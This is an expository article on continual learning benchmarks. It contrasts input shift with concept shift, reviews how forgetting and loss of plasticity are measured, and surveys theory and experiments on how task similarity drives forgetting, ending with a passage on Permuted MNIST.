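# Input Distribution Shift and Concept Shift in Continual Learning Benchmarks

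## Input shift, concept shift, forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution. Developers collect a dataset, shuffle it and train the model on it repeatedly until the error stops falling. In continual learning, the data arrive in sequence, and the model usually has no access to earlier data. Most benchmarks divide the sequence into tasks, which are stretches of training during which the distribution stays fixed. When a task ends, the distribution changes abruptly, and the same neural network continues training from the weights (its adjustable numbers) that it learned on earlier tasks.

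A network can lose performance on earlier tasks while it trains on later ones, which is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" in much of the literature. It can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Forgetting is the older concern, but loss of plasticity affects several kinds of network. The literature review in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) lists reports of it in feedforward, convolutional and residual networks and in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

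Researchers study both problems mainly on artificial task sequences, which they make by changing the images or the labels in a standard image dataset.

### What changes between tasks

Write $x$ for an input, here an image as a list of pixel values, and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes which inputs appear and how often, and $p(y\mid x)$ describes which label belongs to a given input. Input distribution shift, or input shift, is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$ while $p(x)$ stays the same.

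Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the example of a program that picks out relevant property news for someone who wants an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but articles about dwelling houses remain relevant, so the inputs have shifted but the concept has not. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the concept shifts even though the articles are the same as before, because articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses no longer are.

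This vocabulary comes from work on data streams and on mismatches between training and test data, and its definitions have never been consistent. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of training and test data, "covariate shift" for a change in $p(x)$ alone and "concept shift" for a change in $p(y\mid x)$ alone. Among the definitions of covariate shift it collected, one requires $p(y\mid x)$ to change, while the others require it to stay fixed. Gama and colleagues use the terms "virtual" and "real" drift, and their real drift allows $p(x)$ to change as well. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) applied the drift terms to continual learning and separated new examples of known classes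 from new classes. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) introduced the grouping of plasticity benchmarks into input shift and concept shift, which papers such as *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) still use.

Three constructions come up again and again:

- Permuted MNIST starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and for each task applies one new fixed shuffle of the 784 pixel positions to every image while keeping the digit labels.
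- Class relabelling keeps the images and exchanges the names of whole classes, so that every cat may become a "truck" in the next task, but all cats still share a label.
- Random relabelling gives every single image its own fresh random label for each task, so that two cats will usually carry different labels and the network can only memorise.

*NeuMoSync* (2026) describes class relabelling as a mild form of shift, because the new mapping still has structure. Random relabelling has none.

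### Measuring forgetting and plasticity

Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks, or of useful features from them, after training on later ones. The standard way to measure it is to test the network on task 1 when training on that task ends, test it on task 1 again some tasks later, and compare the results. Many papers report the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence. Lesort and colleagues distinguish this evaluation of the final model from cumulative performance, which scores the model on each piece of data as it arrives, while the model is still training. The final score is appropriate when developers will freeze the model before releasing it, and cumulative performance when the model will keep learning in use.

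The features mentioned in the definition are the intermediate quantities that a network's layers compute. The last layer of weights, the output layer, turns them into label scores. Accuracy on an old task can collapse because the output layer has changed, even if the features are still largely usable. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish this case from a real loss of features.

Plasticity needs a measurement on the new task. Kumar and colleagues use the average online task accuracy. If a task lasts $M$ steps from step $t_i$ onwards, and $a_j$ is the accuracy on the batch of examples that arrives at step $j$, then

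$$\text{average online task accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=t_i}^{t_i+M-1}a_j$$

The metric counts accuracy throughout the task, so it measures how fast a network learns. If two networks both finish a task at 95% accuracy, one that reached 95% in the first tenth of the task scores much higher than one that reached it only at the end. If all tasks are equally hard, a score that falls from task to task means the network has lost plasticity.

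Pixel shuffles come close to meeting that assumption. Reordering the pixels of two images in the same way doesn't change the distance between them, and *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) derives, for an idealised infinitely wide network, that a fresh shuffle does not alter the geometry of the learning problem. A later task is then no harder than an early one for a network trained from scratch. When each task brings different classes, some pairs of classes will be easier to tell apart than others, so a trend in raw accuracy is harder to interpret.

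Comparison with a fresh network avoids this difficulty. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build their general definition on it. Take the network that has been through the earlier tasks and a newly initialised one, train both on the current task with the same optimiser, and subtract:

$$\text{loss of plasticity}=\text{loss}(\text{used network after training})-\text{loss}(\text{fresh network after training})$$

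A positive difference means that training on earlier tasks has been harmful. This comparison requires a second training run for each task measured.

Papers also differ in which data they use to measure loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, separate loss of trainability, a reduced ability to fit new training data, from loss of generalizability, a reduced ability to do well on unseen data from the new task. The two do not always occur together. Liu and Mou cite Ash and Adams (2020), who found that networks starting from already trained weights converged faster than fresh ones but generalised worse, a problem that a test of training speed would have missed. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) measures trainability, which it defines as the relative fall in the loss after $k$ gradient steps on the new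 task, and notes that other papers use learning speed or the comparison with a random initialisation.

Whether a study can measure fitting, generalising or both depends largely on the benchmark. In the Permuted MNIST set-up of Kumar and colleagues, each image appears only once per task, so online accuracy reflects both. Their random-label tasks run through the same 1,200 images 400 times, so the score there reflects almost entirely fitting. Random labels also leave nothing to generalise, which is why *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports training accuracy for them and uses permuted and label-shuffled images to test performance on unseen data.

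Forgetting and loss of plasticity can each occur without the other. Resetting a network's weights before every task preserves its full plasticity but makes it forget all earlier tasks. A network whose weights are frozen after task 1 forgets nothing but cannot learn task 2.

### Compatible and contradictory tasks

The significance of forgetting depends largely on whether the old answers are still right. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, use this criterion to distinguish virtual drift from real drift. Under virtual drift, new regions of input space appear and every earlier example keeps its classification, whereas under real drift the classification of the same example may change.

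The shuffled-image tasks are compatible with one another. Each task shuffles the 784 pixels independently, so images from two tasks practically never have the same grey values in all the same positions. No image therefore needs two different labels, and a single function, if it is large enough, could classify the images from every task correctly. It would not need the task label as an input. MNIST digits have a blank border, and each shuffle moves those blank pixels to different positions, which indicate the task. Ordinary training may not find such a function, but the data do not make forgetting old shuffles unavoidable.

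Relabelled tasks contradict each other, and simple arithmetic shows how badly. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) uses a typical random-label set-up: a fixed set of 1,200 images, with labels from ten classes that are independent across tasks. Take two such tasks and a network that gives one answer per image. For 10% of the images the two labels happen to agree, and one answer can be right on both tasks. For the other 90% it can be right on one task at most. The best possible average accuracy over the two tasks is

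$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.55$$

No architecture or training method can exceed 55% here, apart from chance variation in how often the labels agree. Class relabelling gives the same maximum on average if the classes are of equal size, because a random permutation of ten class names leaves an average of one unchanged. With three independent labellings the maximum is 43%, and it falls towards 10% as tasks accumulate.

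A network that has learned the second task perfectly and kept nothing of the first scores 100% on the new labels and 10% on the old ones. Its average of 55% is the highest possible, so no compromise between the two tasks beats complete overwriting on this measure. Perfect accuracy on the new labels requires accuracy on the old ones to fall to chance level, and it would be odd to count that fall as a defect of the network. Cossu and colleagues conclude that a model should not preserve both of two contradictory concepts, but they add that earlier concepts may return, in which case a model that can recall them quickly has an advantage. A drop in accuracy on the old labels does not measure that ability.

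Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, measured how much contradiction between tasks raises the loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared a network that trains on the data of all tasks so far with one that restarts at each task and trains on that task alone. They call the gap between the two networks' losses on the current task, after both have converged, "Instability". In one benchmark they shuffled the pixels inside a central patch of 16, 24 or 32 pixels a side, and in the other they reassigned the labels of 10, 30 or 50% of the training images. Instability was higher with the reassigned labels. They had predicted this because the same input then maps to inconsistent labels.

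The comparison is limited because patch size and percentage of labels share no common unit of severity. It does show that joint training can lose some of its advantage even when tasks are compatible in principle, since larger shuffled patches also reduced that advantage and pixel shuffles never contradict one another.

### The name depends on the viewpoint

A pixel shuffle is not obviously an input shift, because it changes the correct rule from pixel *positions* to digits. Suppose $f$ is the correct rule from the 784 pixel values to the digit, and a new task replaces each image $x$ with its shuffled version $\Pi x$. The correct rule for the new images is $f(\Pi^{-1}x)$, which undoes the shuffle before applying $f$. A first-layer weight that used to multiply a pixel from the centre of the original image may now multiply one from a corner. *NeuMoSync* describes Permuted MNIST as a benchmark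 on which the model must relearn the association between input and label for every task, which would fit concept shift equally well.

One can still say that $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed, but only because the tasks have no images in common. The first task contains no shuffled images, so its data include no labels for them that the second task's labels could contradict.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give another reason for the same doubt. They separate problems in which the input determines the class, such as fraud detection from a customer's behaviour, from problems in which the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. For the second type, they factor the joint distribution as $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ and define concept shift as a change in $p(x\mid y)$ with $p(y)$ fixed. Handwriting plausibly belongs to this type, since the writer has a digit in mind before writing it. Shuffling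 the pixels changes what each digit looks like but not how often it appears, so Permuted MNIST is concept shift by this definition. The usual name reflects a convention about which factorisation to write down, and that choice does not affect whether two tasks require different answers for the same input.

### Whether the network receives a task label

Contradictory tasks no longer conflict once the network receives the task's identity as a second input. This removes the 55% ceiling, because the function to learn becomes $f(x,c)$, where $c$ is the task, and the same image can have one label under $c=1$ and another under $c=2$.

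van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort continual learning problems by this criterion. In task-incremental learning the network knows at test time which task an example belongs to. In domain-incremental learning it does not know, and does not need to find out, because every task uses the same set of possible outputs. In class-incremental learning it must work out the task as well as the answer within the task. Their illustration is Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs that the network learns one after another. The task-incremental version supplies the pair and asks which of its two digits the image shows. The domain-incremental version asks only whether the digit is even or odd, so that 0 and 2 count as the same class. In the class-incremental version the network has to name the digit out of all ten, including digits that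 it never saw side by side in training. The images are identical in all three versions and the difficulty is not.

Pixel shuffles make sense under any of these scenarios because the shuffled image contains enough information to identify its task. Relabelled images look the same in every task, so a model cannot tell from the image which labels apply. Testing old labels is therefore fair only in the task-incremental scenario, and van de Ven and colleagues point out that in this scenario a separate network for each task removes forgetting altogether. The interesting problem is then how much the tasks can share, and how large a network and how much computation this requires.

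Plasticity experiments mostly avoid these issues. Kumar and colleagues don't tell the network when the task switches, even during training, but they score it only on the current labels. The network can learn from its errors that the old labels no longer apply, and it is never tested on them again.

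## How much old knowledge is overwritten: word lists and solvable networks

Forgetting drew wide attention in 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen published *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained small neural networks on addition facts and on lists of paired words. In the addition experiment, most of the second task's inputs were new and every old answer stayed correct, whereas in the word lists, old cues received new answers. The networks forgot almost everything in both experiments, so the type of shift alone does not determine how much a network forgets. Later theory attributes the amount mainly to how much the old and new inputs overlap in the network's features and how much their required answers differ.

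### Addition facts and word lists

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the addition experiment. The network first trained on 17 "ones facts", from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 "twos facts", from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2, without further training on the ones facts. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by trial 15 it was zero.

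Two problems, 1+2 and 2+1, appear in both lists with the same answer, and the other 15 twos facts are new. The lists never give different answers to the same problem, so this is an input shift between compatible tasks, but the network still forgot everything. It even got the two shared problems badly wrong during the first trials on the twos facts. This probably happened because the lists are so similar. For example, 5+1 and 5+2 share an addend but have different sums, so weight changes that teach the network 5+2 also disturb its answer to 5+1.

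For the word lists, McCloskey and Cohen copied an experiment on people by Barnes and Underwood (1959). The participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives, which is concept shift. Barnes and Underwood's scoring did not force people to choose between the two adjectives for a syllable, so competition between the answers could not explain a loss. Memory for the first list declined gradually as people practised the second.

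McCloskey and Cohen added a context pattern to the network's input to indicate which list to use, so the two lists no longer contradicted each other. The network learned every pair when it trained on both lists together, but lost the first list when it trained on them in sequence. People still remembered about half of the first list's answers after the same amount of second-list training, while the network could give almost none. When tested on the first list, it tended to produce something close to the second-list answer. McCloskey and Cohen also tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, adding practice on the first list, and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough.

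These scores may exaggerate the loss. According to French, the early studies counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network needed to relearn the old material, and they often found that a network with a score of zero relearned it very quickly. Later work found cases where networks did not relearn so quickly.

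Severe forgetting also occurs outside artificial networks. French reports that rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. According to French, the earlier training did not help them relearn the 40-second delay any faster, but rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch rapidly between them.

### The effect of one training step on an old answer

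A short calculation shows why overlap between inputs matters so much. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an old input $x$. The network now trains on a new input $x'$ with target $y'$, and its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(x')-y')^2$. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights $w$ by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)\,\nabla f(x')$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla f(x')$, the gradient, lists how strongly the output for $x'$ responds to each weight. A small change in the weights alters the output on the old input by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta w$. Substituting gives

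$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,K(x,x')\,\big(f(x')-y'\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The old answer changes by the product of the error on the new example and $K$, which measures how much the network's answers to the two inputs depend on the same weights. If $K$ is zero, the step does not change the old answer, whatever the new label is. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) uses a more general form of this equation, covering other losses and a set of new examples, for a network in which only the output layer continues to train.

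The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is the input itself, so for inputs of length 1, $K$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. If the model starts from zero weights and learns to output 1 for $x$, its weights become $w=x$.

Now relabel $x$ as −1. Any weights that fit the new label give $f(x)=-1$, and the squared error on the old label is $(-1-1)^2=4$.

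Suppose instead that the label −1 belongs to a different input $x'$, whose cosine similarity to $x$ is 0.15. The model currently outputs 0.15 for $x'$, so that output must fall by 1.15. The smallest weight change that achieves this is $-1.15\,x'$, and repeated gradient steps on $x'$ converge to the same change. The output on the old input falls by $1.15\times0.15=0.1725$, to 0.8275. The squared error on the old task is then about 0.03, less than a hundredth of the error after relabelling.

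The value 0.15 is an estimate of the cosine between two MNIST digits when one of them has shuffled pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. If shuffling makes the two grey values at each position unrelated, their expected product is the squared mean, 0.0171. Dividing this by the mean square of a single pixel, $0.1307^2+0.3081^2=0.1120$, gives 0.15. This overlap exists only because pixel values are never negative. Subtracting the mean from every pixel, a routine preprocessing step, brings the cosine near zero and would remove most of the interference in this example.

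A real task has thousands of inputs, and their small effects can add up. Suppose six new inputs are at right angles to one another, and each has a cosine of 0.15 to $x$ and the label −1. Learning all six lowers $f(x)$ by $6\times0.1725$, to −0.035, so the old answer is lost. If three of the six have the label 1 instead, most of the effect cancels and $f(x)$ ends at 0.865. The example also assumes fixed features. In a network with hidden layers, $K$ depends on the current weights, so the overlap can increase or decrease during training on the new task.

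### Varying the inputs and the rule separately

The linear example extends to any overlap and any pair of labels. Write $r$ for the cosine between old and new input. Let both labels be 1 or −1, and let $s$ be the average of their product, which is 1 if the new label always equals the old one, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they are always opposite. The squared error on the old task, after the model has learned the new one with the smallest weight change, is on average

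$$r^2\,(1-2rs+r^2)$$

| Overlap $r$ | Same answer ($s=1$) | Unrelated answer ($s=0$) | Opposite answer ($s=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.47 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An untrained model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so an error above 1 is worse than no training. The table also suggests why the context pattern helped so little with the word lists. If a cue with one context still has an overlap of 0.9 with the same cue in the other context, unrelated answers raise the error to 1.47. Even when a task label removes the contradiction in the data, it helps only as far as it reduces the overlap in the features.

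Three theories of larger models lead back to this expression. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, assumes that a few hidden variables $z$ generate both the inputs, $x=Az$, and the targets, $y=Bz$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ can change separately between tasks. Their correlations with their old versions are $\rho_a$, the similarity of the input features, and $\rho_b$, the similarity of the rule that leads from the hidden variables to the answer. For a linear network that trains to convergence on unlimited data,

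$$\text{retention}=1-\rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1)$$

The subtracted term is the expression from the linear example with $r=\rho_a$ and $s=\rho_b$. A retention of 1 means the network still does the old task perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than before any training. Retention is −1 when the inputs are the same and the rule is unrelated, and 1 when the inputs are entirely new, whatever the value of $\rho_b$.

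Hiratani also derives how much learning the first task helps with the second before any training on the second, which is $\rho_a(2\rho_b-\rho_a)$. Old inputs with an unrelated rule again give −1, because the network responds strongly to familiar features but produces the wrong outputs. Entirely new inputs give 0, so they protect against forgetting, but the first task doesn't help with the second.

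To test this on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, Hiratani wrote each MNIST digit as a four-bit binary number and used a random projection of the four bits as the target. Shuffling pixels changed the inputs, and replacing part of the projection changed the rule. The network retained the old task well when all the pixels were shuffled but the projection stayed the same. Retention and transfer both fell below zero when the pixels were left in place and the new projection was unrelated to the old one. Hiratani concludes that image permutation is a "relatively harmless" kind of change and that the field should study a wider range of benchmarks.

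Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep the labels and change only the inputs. Their second task rotates the data of the first at random within a subspace, as a mathematically convenient stand-in for shuffling some of the pixels. The fraction of dimensions that rotate is $\alpha$, so $\alpha=0$ repeats the first task and $\alpha=1$ rotates everything. The other variable is spare capacity. The model has $p$ weights and the data of one task occupy $d$ independent directions, which leaves $p-d$ directions unused. In the worst case over datasets, and after scaling for the size of the data and the solution, the expected forgetting for large $p$ approaches

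$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2\ \text{ if } d\ll p,\qquad\qquad 2\alpha\ \text{ if } d=p$$

With ample spare capacity, forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when $\alpha=0.5$, and complete rotation causes no forgetting. The "same answer" column of the table has the same peak, because rotating a fraction $\alpha$ of many dimensions leaves a cosine of about $1-\alpha$ between an input and its rotated version.

Without spare capacity, the peak disappears and complete rotation causes the most forgetting. Only one set of weights fits each task, so learning the second task determines every weight and leaves no freedom to keep the first. Between these extremes, the forgetting after complete rotation is $d/p+2(d/p)^2-(d/p)^3$, where $d/p$ is the fraction of available directions that the data occupy. Forgetting is about 0.01 when that fraction is 1%, 0.12 at 10% and 0.88 at 50%. Two tasks that a large model could fit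 together may therefore conflict in a small one.

Goldfarb and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on MNIST images with the pixels shuffled inside a central square. In a network with 400 units per layer, forgetting peaked when the square was 16 to 24 pixels a side, or between a third and three quarters of the image area. With 20 units per layer, the peak was much flatter, and completely shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. They found the same pattern with handwritten letters. In a wide network, the correlation between the gradient features of original and shuffled digits fell steadily as the square grew and was very low for a full shuffle.

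Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, drop the assumptions about how the data arise. They treat very wide networks with several hidden layers, which fit each new task exactly while changing their weights as little as possible. In a simplified version that keeps the hidden layers fixed, the error on the first task's training data after the second is

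$$F_{2,1}=2\,(\gamma_{\text{RF}}-\gamma_{\text{rule}})$$

Both terms are computed from the output weights that a network would learn from each task alone, projected onto the features that the inputs of both tasks share. The relevant-feature similarity $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ is large when the tasks' answers depend on shared features. The rule similarity $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ is large when the answers also depend on those features in the same way. Forgetting is therefore small if two tasks use different features, or the same features for the same answers, and large if they use the same features for different answers. With a single example per task, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}=(r^2+r^4)/2$ and $\gamma_{\text{rule}}=r^3s$, and the formula again becomes $r^2(1-2rs+r^2)$.

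Shan and colleagues checked the formula on artificial tasks made from photographs labeled 1, −1 or 0. They varied how many images two tasks shared, how many of the images with nonzero labels were shared, and how many of those shared images had flipped labels. The formula predicted forgetting accurately. The overall overlap of input features, regardless of label, had no effect on forgetting. A measure of input shift based only on images therefore cannot predict forgetting, because the shared features may be irrelevant to the labels.

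On standard benchmarks, they found less forgetting after one further task when pixels moved than when each task brought new classes, and more forgetting as more of the pixels moved. Deeper networks, with up to nine hidden layers, forgot less at this stage. Over longer sequences the error on the first task grew roughly as

$$F_{t,1}\approx F_{\max}\big(1-e^{-(t-1)/\tau}\big)$$

where $\tau$ sets how many tasks the growth takes. Two sequences with equally little forgetting after task 2 could differ a great deal later. Similar tasks brought the error quickly to a plateau, whereas dissimilar ones let it build up slowly over many tasks. Depth also slowed the build-up, but it had much less effect on the final level. A test with only two tasks can therefore make a sequence of shuffles look safer than it is.

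### Separate output layers and learned features

The theories so far use one output layer for all tasks. Many experiments give every task its own output layer and leave the old ones untouched, so that only changes in the shared hidden layers can cause forgetting.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, analysed this case with two fixed "teacher" networks that supply the labels and a "student" that learns from one teacher and then the other. The inputs are random numbers from the same distribution throughout, so only the rule changes. The student trains on a fresh example at every step, and Lee and colleagues derived equations for its error over time when the inputs have very many dimensions $D$. In the simplest version each teacher has one hidden unit, with input weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the student has two. The similarity of the tasks is the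 cosine between the teachers' weights,

$$V=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{D}$$

with the weights scaled so that identical teachers give 1. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate $V$. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can assign one hidden unit to each teacher when the teachers are at right angles, and that correlated teachers make this separation harder. With identical teachers the student forgot quickly at first and then recovered.

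Switching teachers could also impair new learning. Students whose two teachers were similar made faster progress on the second at first but then got stuck on a plateau, although a student with fresh random weights would have learned that teacher easily. Only students whose teachers were nearly at right angles left the plateau.

In larger networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the teachers' hidden features separately from the similarity of their output weights. For example, deciding whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than 4 can use the same features with different output weights. The case with the least forgetting depended on when they measured it. Peak forgetting was smallest when the features were unrelated and the output weights identical. By the end of training, forgetting was smallest when both were identical, because relearning the same task caused only temporary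 forgetting. For a fixed sum of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal.

Shan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behaviour with separate output layers. Their analysis covers two tasks and one hidden layer, again with the smallest possible change to the hidden weights. The outcome depends on the number of training examples per task, $P$, relative to the number of hidden units, $N$, and on an overall similarity

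$$\gamma_{\text{sim}}=\gamma_{\text{feature}}+\cos(V_1,V_2)-\frac{V_1^\top P_2V_1}{\lVert V_1\rVert^2}$$

In this formula, $\gamma_{\text{feature}}$ is the overlap of all input features, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the output weights that training on each task alone would produce, and the last term is the share of the old rule that lies in features the new inputs also use. The formula gives 1 for identical tasks, about 0 for tasks without common features, and −1 for identical inputs with the opposite rule.

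If $P/N<1$, a new output layer can fit the second task using the existing features, and the network forgets nothing. If $P/N$ lies between 1 and $1/\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2$, the hidden weights have to change, but only in ways that leave the old outputs intact. The network still forgets nothing and fits all the new training data, but it fails completely on unseen data from the new task. Above $1/\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2$, it partly forgets the first task and generalises on the second.

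Shan and colleagues call the failure in the middle range "catastrophic anterograde interference". The network loses generalizability but not trainability, compared with one that learned the second task alone. The range extends up to 1.4 examples per hidden unit for one pair of similar tasks ($\gamma_{\text{sim}}=0.84$) and up to 3.7 for a less similar pair ($\gamma_{\text{sim}}=0.52$). For $\gamma_{\text{sim}}\le0$, which includes fully shuffled MNIST (0) and opposite labels on the same images (negative), the range has no upper limit. The result concerns training that strongly resists changes to the hidden weights, so it does not show that ordinary training fails on these benchmarks. Under the training studied, a network can get a perfect score for remembering the first task while learning nothing useful from the second.

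### Real images and human learners

Ramasesh and colleagues measured forgetting in deep convolutional networks for images. One of their benchmarks splits the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five, usually with a separate output layer for each, so both the images and the classes change. For a cleaner input shift, they built tasks from CIFAR-100, which groups its hundred classes into superclasses. The network predicts the same superclasses in every task, but the classes within them change. For instance, "aquatic mammals" could mean beavers in one task and whales in the next.

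On both benchmarks, the layers near the output changed most during the second task. Freezing the lowest layers hardly affected accuracy on the new task. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, resetting the highest layers, except the output layer, to their state after the first task recovered much of the lost accuracy. The forgetting therefore involved the features just below the output layer, not just a mismatch in the output layer itself.

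They then varied how similar the classes were, and the results of two experiments seemed to conflict. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. But when the first task contained two animals and two objects, a network trained on a second task with objects forgot the old object classes more than the old animal classes.

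Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation is that similarity depends on the features the network has learned as well as on the pictures. A network first trained only on objects has no reason to represent animals differently, so animals overlap with the old features but require different answers. A first task with both kinds of picture trains the network to keep them apart, so later training on objects barely affects animals. To test this, they added a third category, "other", to a two-class first task and filled it with pictures from the remaining classes. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently and could reduce forgetting. When they made the second task by blending old and new data in varying proportions, forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

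In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025), people and networks learned task A, then task B, and were then tested on task A again. The rule in task B was the same as in task A, near it or far from it. In a summary of the work, Holton (2025) reports that people and networks learned a near rule faster than a far one but then did worse on returning to task A. The networks reused their existing features for the near rule, which sped up learning and overwrote the old knowledge. For the far rule, they formed features at right angles to the old ones.

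The comparison changes the lesson of 1989 somewhat, because people also showed the kind of interference found in networks. Some, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", transferred more from the first task and suffered more interference, while "splitters" transferred less and avoided the interference. Networks whose hidden features changed substantially in training behaved like lumpers, and those whose features stayed close to their random starting values behaved like splitters. In a related result, *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports that two tasks learned by a network interfered with each other when their dimensions were similar but not identical, and did not when their dimensions were unrelated.

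### Disagreements about intermediate similarity

The work above supports the common claim that intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting, but only under certain conditions. The papers disagree partly because they use "similarity" to mean different things. Goldfarb and colleagues vary the inputs and keep the labels, Lee and colleagues vary the teacher and keep the input distribution, and Ramasesh and colleagues mostly change images and classes together.

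In Hiratani's formula, forgetting peaks at an intermediate input similarity $\rho_a$ only if the rule is almost unchanged, with a rule similarity $\rho_b$ above $2\sqrt2/3$, or about 0.94. This peak is the worst case overall only when $\rho_b$ is above about 0.96. Below that, identical inputs cause the most forgetting. Even where the peak exists, its error is only 0.0625, compared with 2 for old inputs with unrelated answers. A full pixel shuffle and a relabelling lie at opposite ends of the input similarity scale, so the dispute over intermediate values has little bearing on how the two compare.

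Spare capacity accounts for another part. Evron and colleagues had found that two linear tasks interfere most when their data lie at an angle of 45 degrees, which seems to contradict the finding that a complete rotation can be worst. Goldfarb and colleagues resolve this by showing that, in two dimensions, a completely random rotation turns a single data direction by about 45 degrees on average, which is the angle at which the tasks interfere most. The angle is nearly 90 degrees in thousands of dimensions, and the interference vanishes.

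Learned features affect how much a network forgets when the rule changes. At any fixed overlap between the inputs, the expression $r^2(1-2rs+r^2)$ gives more forgetting the further the new answers are from the old. But Holton and colleagues found more forgetting when the new rule was near the old one than when it was far from it. Both results can hold if the overlap depends on the rule. The orthogonal features that their networks formed for dissimilar tasks suggest that it does. A model with fixed features cannot reduce the overlap in this way.

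Training length may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Hiratani's experiments with shuffled digits, a peak at intermediate input similarity disappeared after long training. Shan and colleagues, whose networks fit every task exactly, also found that forgetting rose steadily with the share of shuffled pixels. But Goldfarb and colleagues still saw a peak in their wide networks after 100 passes through the data on each task, so training length cannot be the whole explanation.

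## Permuted MNIST: the same digits with shuffled pixels

Researchers first used Permuted MNIST to train networks on a few shuffles and check whether they could still classify digits in the earlier pixel orders. In later studies, researchers use hundreds or thousands of shuffles and check whether a network can still learn a new one. The two kinds of study reach different conclusions partly because a problem that is severe after 800 tasks can be barely noticeable after ten.

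### The construction and what it requires of each layer

Each task shuffles the 784 pixels of every MNIST image using the same new random reordering and keeps the labels. The network continues from the weights it already has. There are $784!$, or about $10^{1930}$, possible reorderings, so a sequence practically never repeats a task. On average, two random reorderings put one of the 784 pixels in the same position.

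A shuffle affects the first layer most directly. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w\cdot x$. After a shuffle $\Pi$, the old weights multiply the wrong pixels, but the same weights in the new order would give exactly the old sum:

$$(\Pi w)\cdot(\Pi x)=w\cdot x$$

A network that has solved one task could therefore solve the next by reordering its first-layer weights, without changing any later layer. In a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units and ten outputs, the first layer holds about 1.6 million of the 9.6 million weights, so more than 80% of the weights could stay the same. But gradient descent has no operation for reordering weights. It adjusts all layers at once, so the later layers train on nearly arbitrary inputs until the first layer has adapted.

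A network that has only reordered its first-layer weights can no longer classify images in the old pixel order. To handle both orders, it needs first-layer units suited to each, and later layers that can ignore the units that don't fit the current image.

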